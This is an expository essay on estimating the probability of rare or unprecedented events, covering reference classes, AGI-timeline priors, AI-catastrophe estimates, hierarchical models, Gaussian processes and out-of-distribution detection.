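If the record begins with the first event because nobody knows what came before, that event carries no information and the exponent becomes −S. With no events at all, the formula reduces to T / (T + t). After ten years without an event, the chance of no event is then 10/11 over the next year, 1/2 over the next ten years and 1/4 over the next thirty.

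Their real example is the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and 2030. Here they leave out the imaginary event that the formula above counts besides the real ones, which changes the exponent to −(S − 1). The last three such earthquakes then give 62%, or 77% with the imaginary event included, against 76% by Laplace's rule applied month by month. The choice of rule hardly matters with the last fourteen, which go back to 1906 and give 56% without the imaginary event, 58% with it, and 60% by Laplace's rule applied year by year.

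When no events have occurred, the choice matters a great deal. The unit-free prior alone then gives no usable answer, so the estimate depends on the imaginary event. Sevilla and Erdil warn that adding this event makes very low rates artificially unlikely. Their formula gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Forecasters can sometimes use past events to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind never seen before. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky explained a formula for this that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance as the share of events so far that are the only one of their kind. If 50 of 1,000 recorded terrorist attacks were in cities attacked only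 once, the chance that the next is in a new city is about 5%. Orlitsky and his students applied such estimates to more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities, and the predictions matched the actual numbers well. The method needs many kinds of event, some of them rare, and Orlitsky argued that it cannot predict a single yes-or-no event, such as a nuclear war next year.

### Mid-air collisions

In aviation insurance, an estimate based on zero events seems to have worked well. At the same National Academies workshop, the insurance analyst Markus Gesmann recalled that when someone first proposed insurance against mid-air collisions between airliners, none had happened. A simple Bayesian model put the chance at about 14% a year. From 1955 to 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths, or 18% a year.

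Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, gets the 14% by applying Laplace's rule to five years without a collision, which gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, with a 95% range from 0 to 39%. The unit of time makes little difference here, since counting the same record as sixty months gives 16% for the next year and the time-invariant formula gives 17%. The length of the record matters much more, as thirty years without a collision would have given 3%.

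Gesmann's calculation is a later reconstruction. In January 1955 the insurer's chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, wrote that "other conditions remaining equal" one might expect anything from 0 to 4 collisions in ten years, as quoted by the American Academy of Actuaries. He based this on neighbouring cases, using data about airline accidents in general, and not on an empty record. He also advised buying reinsurance. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two more over New York in 1960, killing 134.

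Closer neighbours existed as well. The Harvard Crimson's *The Crowded Sky* counted almost seventy collisions involving civil aircraft between 1950 and the Grand Canyon disaster, and cited a pilots' association's figure of four near-collisions a day involving airliners. It wrongly added that none of the earlier collisions had involved passenger planes. In April 1954 a military trainer and a Trans-Canada airliner had collided over Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, killing 37 people. Only collisions between two airliners had no recent cases, though two airliners had collided over Picardy, France, in 1922, killing seven people.

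The workshop's arithmetic is correct, since 11/60 is 18%, but the comparison is loose. Accident lists now show 12 collisions with more than 100 deaths in those sixty years, or 20% a year. In seven of them, the other aircraft was a military or private plane. The other five were between two airliners, the class that had no recent cases in 1955, and give a rate of 8% a year. The estimate of 14% was right to within a factor of two on either count, which is good for a forecast from no events. But the rate was not constant, since eight of the 12 collisions happened before 1980, when far fewer aircraft were flying. This is also only one forecast, and people retell it because it succeeded.

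### Borrowing a starting rate from similar goals

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deals with cases where a long wait was likely from the start. He wanted a prior for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

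The same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast, and anyone who rejects those figures has to reject the 20% too, because it still reflects some of the rule's initial optimism.

Davidson keeps the form of the rule and replaces its starting point. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

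1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With v at 1 the chance falls to 1/150, with v at 10 only to 1/105, and with v at 0.1 all the way to 1/600. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable. With v at 1, the chance of success at some point in the next m trials works out as m / (N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule corresponds to N = 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%, for the 16 years up to 2036. With N = 300 the result is 16/379, or 4.2%.

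The value of N has to come from other research goals, and Davidson uses four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since the list leaves out failures, he lowers the estimate to about 1/300 a year. He considers this the most relevant class.
- **Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** If the method gave all of them a high chance, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade. This suggests a chance below 1/100.
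- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Counting two of these in history gives an upper limit of 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson has the best data for this class but thinks it the least like AGI.

He settles on a starting chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. He considers all four arguments weak and says that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The starting chance affects the result far more than v does. Varying v within his preferred range changes the probability by less than two or three percentage points.

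All these rules assume that the chance of success, though unknown, stays the same from one trial or one year to the next. Davidson relaxes this assumption by changing what counts as a trial. He defines a trial as a given percentage increase in either the total work done by researchers or the computing power behind the largest AI systems, so a year of rapid growth contains more trials than a year of slow growth. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when he counts research work and to 15% when he counts computing power. He uses a similar adjustment to answer the objection that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial reduces the 4.2% to 0.22%, but weighting each year by its technological progress reduces it only to 3.1%.

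Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, so that success is very unlikely at first, then becomes more likely, and later less so. After a few decades, its predictions were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. Weighing the different versions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

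The calculation takes no account of progress except that AGI does not exist yet. If each year counts as one trial, the estimate therefore falls slightly with every further year without AGI, even if AI systems improve enormously in that time. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, because he wants a prior that such evidence can then update. Using his 8% as a forecast without that update would be a mistake.

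### Comparison classes for an AI catastrophe

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied reference classes to a question with even fewer neighbours, namely what superhuman AI would do to humanity in its first fifty years. He estimated both the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. His main results are:

| Comparison class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
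|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | |
| Species wiped out by a more intelligent newcomer | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents with current AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| **Control of resources** | | | |
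| Work and output open to automation | 34.3% | 69.3% | 30.5% |
| Governments and corporations | 4.7% | 50% | 20% |
| Major inventions that transformed society | 1.3% | 17.8% | 13.7% |
| More intelligent species | near 0 | 50% | 6.0% |

The weighted mean for extinction is more than a thousand times higher in the class of species than in the class of known threats. Within the class of species, the highest figures come from large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For the share of resources under AI control, the range is 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He concludes that extinction is too likely to ignore, but that most classes don't support a probability above 50%. He also concludes that AI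 control of resources is considerably more likely than extinction.

The figures are rough, as Freitas-Groff says. At least one, the 30.5% for automation, is impossible because it is lower than the smallest value in its class. Some classes measure something other than the outcome in question. Car recalls, for example, are product failures but not catastrophes. Freitas-Groff calls his method of getting from past AI incidents to eight billion deaths a "tenuous and poor fit".

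The class of inventions has the same problem as the earthquake-free decade. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate comes entirely from a rule much like Laplace's, which gives 0.5 / (n + 1) after n harmless inventions. The lowest estimate, 0.6%, corresponds to about 81 separate inventions, and the highest, 6.3%, to about seven broad categories. The estimate therefore changes tenfold depending on whether one counts, say, each new weapon or all weapons together. Freitas-Groff also mentions that people can only look back on a history that humanity survived, so the absence of past extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of past plane crashes would be.

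### The objection that no class is suitable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecast from past cases is reliable only to the extent that the process behind them resembles the process behind the new case. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the data used, which insurers can tolerate. Comparison cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far harder to forecast than any of these, because we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial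 revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They accept that scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, even though there is no precedent for that in the record either. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. This is extrapolation, but a well-understood physical relation supports it. No comparable relation connects the failures of present AI systems to human extinction.

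Track records also cannot settle which forecaster has chosen the better class. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better. The number is so large partly because they have the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, something like 100,000 would probably be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could collect on questions without precedent. In practice, then, nobody could use a track record to correct a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

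Freitas-Groff replies to a milder version of the objection, that each side will just keep citing the reference classes it favours, which critics call "reference-class tennis". He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. The last point is the strongest. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% has to think that AI resembles a new species or a new invention more than an asteroid, and others can question that directly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that past cases can give qualitative insights, and they object to the numbers mainly because governments owe citizens a justification for costly policies.

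The spread of results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the truth may lie outside it, even though any average of the classes, weighted or not, must lie within it. How much the classes constrain an estimate also depends on the question. For AGI by 2036, Davidson's widest defensible range of starting chances, from 1/3000 to 1/50, moves the answer from 0.5% to 12%, a factor of about 23. The mean chance of extinction varies across Freitas-Groff's classes by a factor of more than 1,200. Davidson could draw on research goals that people had reached, some of them after decades of work. None of Freitas-Groff's classes contains a human extinction, so every figure in them depends on an assumption about how to infer the chance of extinction from events that did happen.

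## How uncertainty should grow with distance from the known cases

A forecaster who has averaged some neighbouring cases must also estimate a range for how far the new case could be from that average. The less the new case resembles the known ones, the wider this range should be. Weighting the known cases by similarity doesn't ensure this by itself, but two standard statistical models do widen the range. Hierarchical models widen it for a case from an unobserved group, and Gaussian processes widen it for a case at a measurable distance from the known ones.

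### Forecasting for a new group

Suppose five cities have each run the same job-training scheme for 2,000 people, and 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the participants found work. A sixth city is about to start. Pooling all 10,000 people gives a rate of 50% with a margin of error of one percentage point. That margin would be right if every city had the same underlying rate, but the five differ by far more than one point, and the sixth could differ from them too.

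In a hierarchical model, each city has its own rate, and these rates come from a common distribution, usually a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The people in a city are evidence about that city's rate, and the cities are evidence about μ and τ. A forecast for a new city depends on μ and τ, so its sample size is closer to five than to 10,000.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, give a simple formula for such forecasts. They had in mind meta-analysis, which combines separate studies of one question, so their groups are studies. An approximate 95% range for the true value in a new group is

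average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of groups falls. It is 3.18 for five groups, 2.18 for fourteen and close to 1.96 for very many. In the example, the estimate of τ is 7.9 points and SE is 7.9/√5 = 3.5 points, so the range is 50 ± 28, or 22% to 78%. Training more people in the same five cities would hardly narrow it. Adding cities would shrink SE and t but not τ itself, so if τ really is 7.9, the range can never be narrower than about ±15 points.

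A range for a new group can lead to a different conclusion from a range for the average. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The average deficit was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.55, but the range for a new study was −0.12 to 0.84, which includes no deficit. This is common in medicine. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a survey of meta-analyses that had found a clear average effect. In about 70% of them, the range for a new study included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

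### Why a handful of groups is not enough

The formula depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups. For the five cities, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 5 to 23 points. With only three groups, t also rises to 12.7. Flyvbjerg gives average cost overruns for three groups: rail, bridges and tunnels, and roads. From these, the formula predicts an average overrun of 33% for a fourth type of transport project, plus or minus about 180 points. A more useful range requires outside knowledge of how much project types tend to differ.

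That knowledge affects the answer even with more groups. Higgins and colleagues got their range of −0.12 to 0.84 using a prior that treats all values of τ as equally likely. Another common prior gave −0.01 to 0.73.

The estimate of τ is often close to zero just because the studies are small and few. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) discusses six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure. The estimated variance between trials is near zero, but its confidence interval extends to 0.285 (on a logarithmic scale). At that upper end, a typical trial's result would differ from the average by a factor of about 1.7. Noma and Schwarzer draw a plausible τ, then a plausible average given that τ, then a result for a new trial, and repeat this thousands of times so that the range doesn't rely on a single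 estimate of τ. On average, iron reduced the risk of a bad outcome to about 0.8 times what it would have been. The formula's range for a new trial is 0.58 to 1.14, and theirs is 0.49 to 1.20.

Simulations confirm that the simpler ranges are too narrow. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that with seven studies, most methods' 95% ranges contained on average only 80% to 90% of the possible new results. An earlier method that also draws many values of τ reached 94%. But that method's individual ranges varied widely, and a forecaster with only one range can't tell how much it contains. With five studies that differed a lot, 60% of the ranges contained more than 99% of the possible new results, while a few contained only 20% to 60%.

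A hierarchical model handles new evidence well. Suppose 14 of the first 20 participants in the sixth city find work, which is 70%. A sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the spread between cities. The model therefore moves only a third of the way from 50% to 70% and estimates 57%. If the rate is still 70% after 200 participants, the estimate rises to 67%. Huttegger's rule with a fixed discount does not adjust in this way.

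The model's main limitation is that it treats all new groups alike. Higgins and colleagues justify this by assuming that the groups are exchangeable. If the sixth city is in a deep recession and the other five were not, that assumption fails, but the formula would still give 22% to 78%, the same range as for a city much like the first five.

### How a Gaussian process works

A Gaussian process makes the range depend on how far the new case is from each known one. It treats the outcome of every possible case as uncertain and assumes that any finite set of these outcomes has a joint normal distribution. The forecaster first chooses a prior mean, usually zero after subtracting some baseline, and a function called the kernel, which gives the covariance between the outcomes of any two cases. The textbook chapter *Regression* uses the most common one:

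k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as cases become more different. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far apart two cases must be before their outcomes can differ much. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between outcomes is 0.61 for cases one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.0003 at four.

The forecaster then works out what the known outcomes, y, imply for a new case x. If there is no measurement error, the prediction is a normal distribution with

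mean = k′K⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − k′K⁻¹k

Here k is the list of covariances between the new case and each known one (k′ is the same list written as a row), and K is the table of covariances among the known cases. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any data, and falls by the amount the known cases explain. Multiplying by K⁻¹ avoids double counting when known cases resemble one another. If the outcomes are noisy, the forecaster adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

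Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance and the length scale are both 1, and two known cases, at 0 and 2, each have outcome 1. At x = 1, halfway between them, the covariance with each is 0.61. If the two cases were unrelated, each would reduce the variance by 0.61² = 0.37, or 0.74 in total. Because they are slightly correlated, they reduce it by only 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The forecast is 1.07, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 2.23. At x = 4, the case at 2 reduces the variance by about 0.02 and the case at 0 by almost nothing, which leaves 0.98. The forecast is 0.12, close to the prior mean, with a 95% range from −1.82 to 2.06.

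Other methods can make almost the same central forecast but give narrower ranges farther from the known cases. In *Inference at the data's edge*, Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024) compared a Gaussian process with a related method that also returns to the average away from the data. That method computes its uncertainty as if the fitted curve were correct, and its range narrows beyond the last known case because every version of the curve returns to the same average. They also fitted a quadratic curve, whose range widens away from the centre of the data, whether or not there are known cases nearby. In their simulation, only the Gaussian process's range contained the true curve throughout the region beyond the data.

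### When the widening is wrong

The variance formula uses the positions of the known cases but not their outcomes. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) calls this "somewhat disappointing". In the example, suppose the outcome is 5 at x = 0 and −5 at x = 2. The forecast at x = 1 is 0. With the kernel fixed, the variance there is still 0.35, which gives a range of −1.16 to 1.16. If the outcome jumps from 5 to −5 at a single point, the true value at x = 1 is either 5 or −5, both of which are outside that range.

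A sensible forecaster would notice that outcomes of 5 and −5 are implausible when the prior variance is 1. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) shows that estimating the kernel's overall scale from the data partly protects against overconfidence. In the example, the best-fitting scale multiplies every variance by about 29, which widens the range at x = 1 to ±6.3, enough to include both values. The Student-t process makes a similar adjustment automatically. But both corrections multiply the variance by the same factor everywhere, so neither shows where the jump is.

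Several newer methods do locate jumps. In *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) fit each prediction to nearby cases and add a feature that marks regions with different levels of outcome. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) tests a neural network on simulated data with a jump 6.5 times the size of the noise. Compared with an ordinary Gaussian process, the network reduced prediction error by 14% with two features and by 28% with four, and its ranges were wider near the jump. These methods need known cases on both sides of the jump, so they can't help with a novel question if the jump lies beyond all the known cases.

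Fitting the length scale to the data causes a different problem, because a long length scale fits best when past outcomes have changed smoothly, and the model then treats distant cases as close. In the example with cases at 0 and 2, raising ℓ from 1 to 5 reduces the variance at x = 4 from 0.98 to 0.04, and the range shrinks from ±1.9 to ±0.4. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, prove that for a sufficiently smooth curve, the fitted length scale grows without limit as cases accumulate, whether it is chosen by maximum likelihood or by predicting cases left out of the fit. The growth can be slow. For one important class of curves, the guaranteed minimum rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of cases, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 between 100 and 10,000 cases.

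A long length scale is appropriate among the known cases, where the curve is smooth, but it leads to overconfidence if the curve stops being smooth beyond them. A long, quiet record therefore makes the model most confident that the old pattern will continue, though the record contains no evidence about whether it will.

Far from all the known cases, the mean and variance return to their prior values. Cho and colleagues call this "full ignorance", though the forecaster has still set limits on it by choosing the prior. They rescale the known outcomes to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and use these values for the prior. Their forecast for a very distant case is therefore the average of the known outcomes, with a range based on how much those outcomes varied. This is close to applying the base rate of the known cases to a situation that has almost nothing in common with them.

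The prior mean matters just as much for a yes-or-no question, where a forecaster can apply the same method to the log-odds. A prior mean of 0 then means a probability of 50%, and a prior mean of −4.6 means 1%. Two forecasters who start from these values but use the same data and kernel will nearly agree about familiar cases and differ by 49 percentage points about a very distant one.

### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

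In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (October 2026), Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis measured how reliable such ranges remain as conditions change. They tested 12 methods, each with a target of 95% coverage, on seven public engineering data sets, and repeated each test five times. They tuned every method using only data from the original conditions, as an engineer would have to before putting a model into use.

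Each data set had three grades of difficulty. With no shift, the test cases were a random sample from the same conditions as the training cases. With a soft shift, the test cases were mostly at one end of the range, such as the hotter days at a power plant, but training cases still covered the whole range. (The jet-engine data had no such scale, so there the training data included a few engines with the new fault.)

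The hard shift took two forms. In five data sets, every test case was beyond the training range: older concrete, buildings with more glazing, hotter days at the power plant, and higher speeds for yacht hulls and a ship's engine. In the other two, the inputs looked familiar but the conditions had changed. One covered jet engines with a new type of fault, and the other covered an air-quality sensor that was calibrated before December and then used through the winter.

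The table gives average coverage across the seven data sets. The last column is the average width of the ranges under hard shift, as a percentage of the full range of outcomes in each data set.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
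| Monte Carlo dropout (neural network) | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble (five neural networks) | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformalised quantile regression (trees) | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Quantile regression forest (trees) | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| LightGBM quantile (trees) | 81% | 81% | 48% | 25% |
| Split conformal (trees) | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
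| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
| NGBoost (trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Weighted conformal (trees)* | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

*Only for cases where the method gave a finite range. Under hard shift, it gave none for 85% of cases on average.

None of the 11 methods that always gave a range widened it enough under hard shift. The two based on Gaussian processes came closest, and their ranges were also the widest. The conformal methods adjust a model's ranges using its errors on held-out cases. Under soft shift, the conformal Gaussian process had 90% coverage even in the worst-covered subgroup of cases, against 79% for the ordinary Gaussian process.

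The results behind the hard-shift averages were very uneven. The conformal Gaussian process covered 100% of the concrete cases and 99% of the jet engines, but only 32% of the yachts, where water resistance rises steeply with speed. It did well on the engines partly because its ranges already spanned 74% of the full range before any shift.

Decision-tree methods failed most predictably, because a tree gives the same answer for every case beyond its last dividing point. In the building data, the heating load at 40% glazing averaged 25.4 kWh per square metre. The tree methods had no training cases above 25% glazing, and two of them predicted 22.8, the value they had fitted at 25%. The Gaussian process predicted 21.9 because it was returning to its prior mean, but its range widened. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. For the tree methods that always gave a range, coverage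 was 2% to 4% on this data set and zero on the yacht data.

For the Gaussian process, the choice of kernel made a large difference. With the kernel described above, it covered every ship-engine case, but its ranges were useless because they were on average twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Tuning on the original conditions selected a different family of kernels, which reduced coverage to 80%. On the building data, the same change raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, settings that did better in validation on the original conditions also tended to do better with no shift or a soft shift (correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but under hard shift the correlation was only 0.04.

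The air-quality sensor data showed the weakness in the variance formula. At most 1.6% of the winter cases fell outside the training range on any single feature, so the formula provided little basis for widening a Gaussian process's ranges. But the cold and the sensor's age had changed how its readings related to the true level of carbon monoxide. The two Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage of all the methods in this test, at 71% to 72%, while the best method reached 92%. The ordinary Gaussian process's coverage stayed between 69% and 74% each month from December to March.

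Seven data sets are too few to rank the methods, and Lawal and colleagues found no reliable difference between them in overall quality under hard shift. They conclude that trustworthy ranges beyond the data need other information, such as physical laws or a few measurements from the new conditions. They also advise reporting results for several kernels where extrapolation is likely. Someone estimating a novel case can likewise report results for several length scales and priors, including mixture priors that reserve some probability for a break with the old pattern. If a decision would change when ℓ goes from 1 to 5, the known cases aren't enough to decide it.

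## Detecting inputs that differ from the known cases

Widening a range for distant cases only helps if someone can tell that a new case is distant. In machine learning, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program meant to do this. It gives each input a score for unfamiliarity. If the score is below a threshold, the system makes its prediction. Otherwise, the detector flags the input, and the system can decline to answer or ask a person. Engineers rarely have examples of the novel inputs in advance, so they usually set the threshold from known cases, for instance so that 95% of a held-out sample of those cases passes.

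### Three ways to score an input

The score that takes the least computation is a classifier's confidence. A network that tells cats from dogs produces a number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing e^logit for each label by the sum of e^logit over all labels. Logits of 5 for dog and 1 for cat give dog a probability of 98%. The detector flags the input if the largest probability is too low. But the probabilities for cat and dog always add to 100%, so even a picture of an aeroplane gets at least 50% for one of them, and may well get 98%.

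Other detectors measure distance. They describe each input by the numbers in one of the network's last layers, called its features, and compare these with the features of the known cases. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to, say, the tenth-closest known case. The Mahalanobis distance compares the input with the average of the known cases and allows for how their features vary together:

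distance² = (z − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the list of the input's features, μ is the average and Σ is the table of covariances. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. One person is two standard deviations above average on both, and another is two above on height and two below on weight. In a straight line, both are 2.8 units from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because tall people are usually heavy and the second combination is rare. With several classes, the detector uses the distance to the closest class average.

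The third approach fits a generative model, which estimates how likely the known source is to produce a given input. The detector flags inputs with a low likelihood.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as the probability that a detector scores a random known input as more familiar than a random novel one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the definition compares one known input with one novel input, AUROC is the same whether novel inputs make up half of the total or one in a million.

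A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still perform poorly when novel inputs are rare. Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution, and those of novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.33 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose also that 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel. A threshold that flags 1% of the known inputs would catch about 50 of the novel ones and raise 999 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to catch 95 of the novel inputs would increase the false alarms to about 25,000.

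In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) fine-tuned a network on 5,000 photos of animals and vehicles and used pictures of house numbers as novel inputs. A confidence score distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.91, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers also flagged 35% of the familiar photos.

Detection can be much worse when there are few known cases. After training on only 500 handwritten digits, an ordinary network was usually more confident about characters from other alphabets than about digits, giving an AUROC of 0.15. Averaging the predictions of 500 networks drawn from a Bayesian model raised the AUROC to 0.99. Replacing confidence with nearest-neighbour distance in the original network also raised it to 0.99.

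### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores based on classifier confidence or feature distance don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. Low confidence means the classifier is unsure which known label fits, and a large distance means the input's features are unusual. Either can be true of a familiar input and false of a novel one.

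In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. It had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, so their features almost completely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar images and high on novel ones. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, show several objects, so confidence in any one label is rightly low even though the photos are familiar. When Li and colleagues used confidence to tell these photos from images of new kinds of object, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 image models on three sets of novel images, with a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photos. On average, the models also accepted 66.5% of the novel images. The figure ranged from 45% to 83%, and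 the largest model did best.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the detection error better scoring could fix by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on the hardest set. They call this remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a particular novel set raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one novel set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

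Low likelihood under a model of the known cases is also an unreliable sign of novelty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is novel depend on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | known), and a generative model of the known cases gives only the denominator. In one example, known and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs of 2 and −2 are equally unlikely under the known source, but the odds of being novel are about 3,000 times higher for the first. Flagging unlikely inputs under the correct model of the known source gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the known inputs far below zero gives 0.92, because higher inputs are then always less likely under the model. If the novel inputs were around −2 instead, the same wrong model would score 0.08.

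### Proposed remedies and replies

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies. One, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new kinds of image but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions, such as blurred photos. Another adds a class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

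A more principled approach is to measure uncertainty about which model is right, using Bayesian methods or several separately trained networks. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs can still occur. In their demonstration, detection got worse with more data. However, Raina and Schmah's Bayesian detectors improved on average as the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 cases, so the decline does not necessarily begin early.

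*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the argument but finds that its practical importance varies. Across 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents, a linear classifier with labelled examples of the novel inputs reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples usually did worse. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 when a network trained on animals and vehicles had to detect house numbers, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most novel classes close to the known ones. It reached 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.60. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows steadily as novel inputs get closer to the known ones, because the measure of closeness was a detector's score.

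Mistakes in a test can also lower a detector's score. One document benchmark used memos as the novel class, although the detector's known cases included memos. The detector correctly treated them as familiar and scored 0.326. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. The same kind of mistake did not turn up in any of 24 standard pairings of known and novel images.

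### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues call the detection of novel inputs learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible as known cases accumulate, whichever of the permitted sources the inputs come from. No algorithm can achieve this if the sources are unrestricted. When the known and novel sources can both produce a certain input, a detector should accept it if novel inputs are very rare and flag it if they are very common, but the known cases contain no information about how common novel inputs are.

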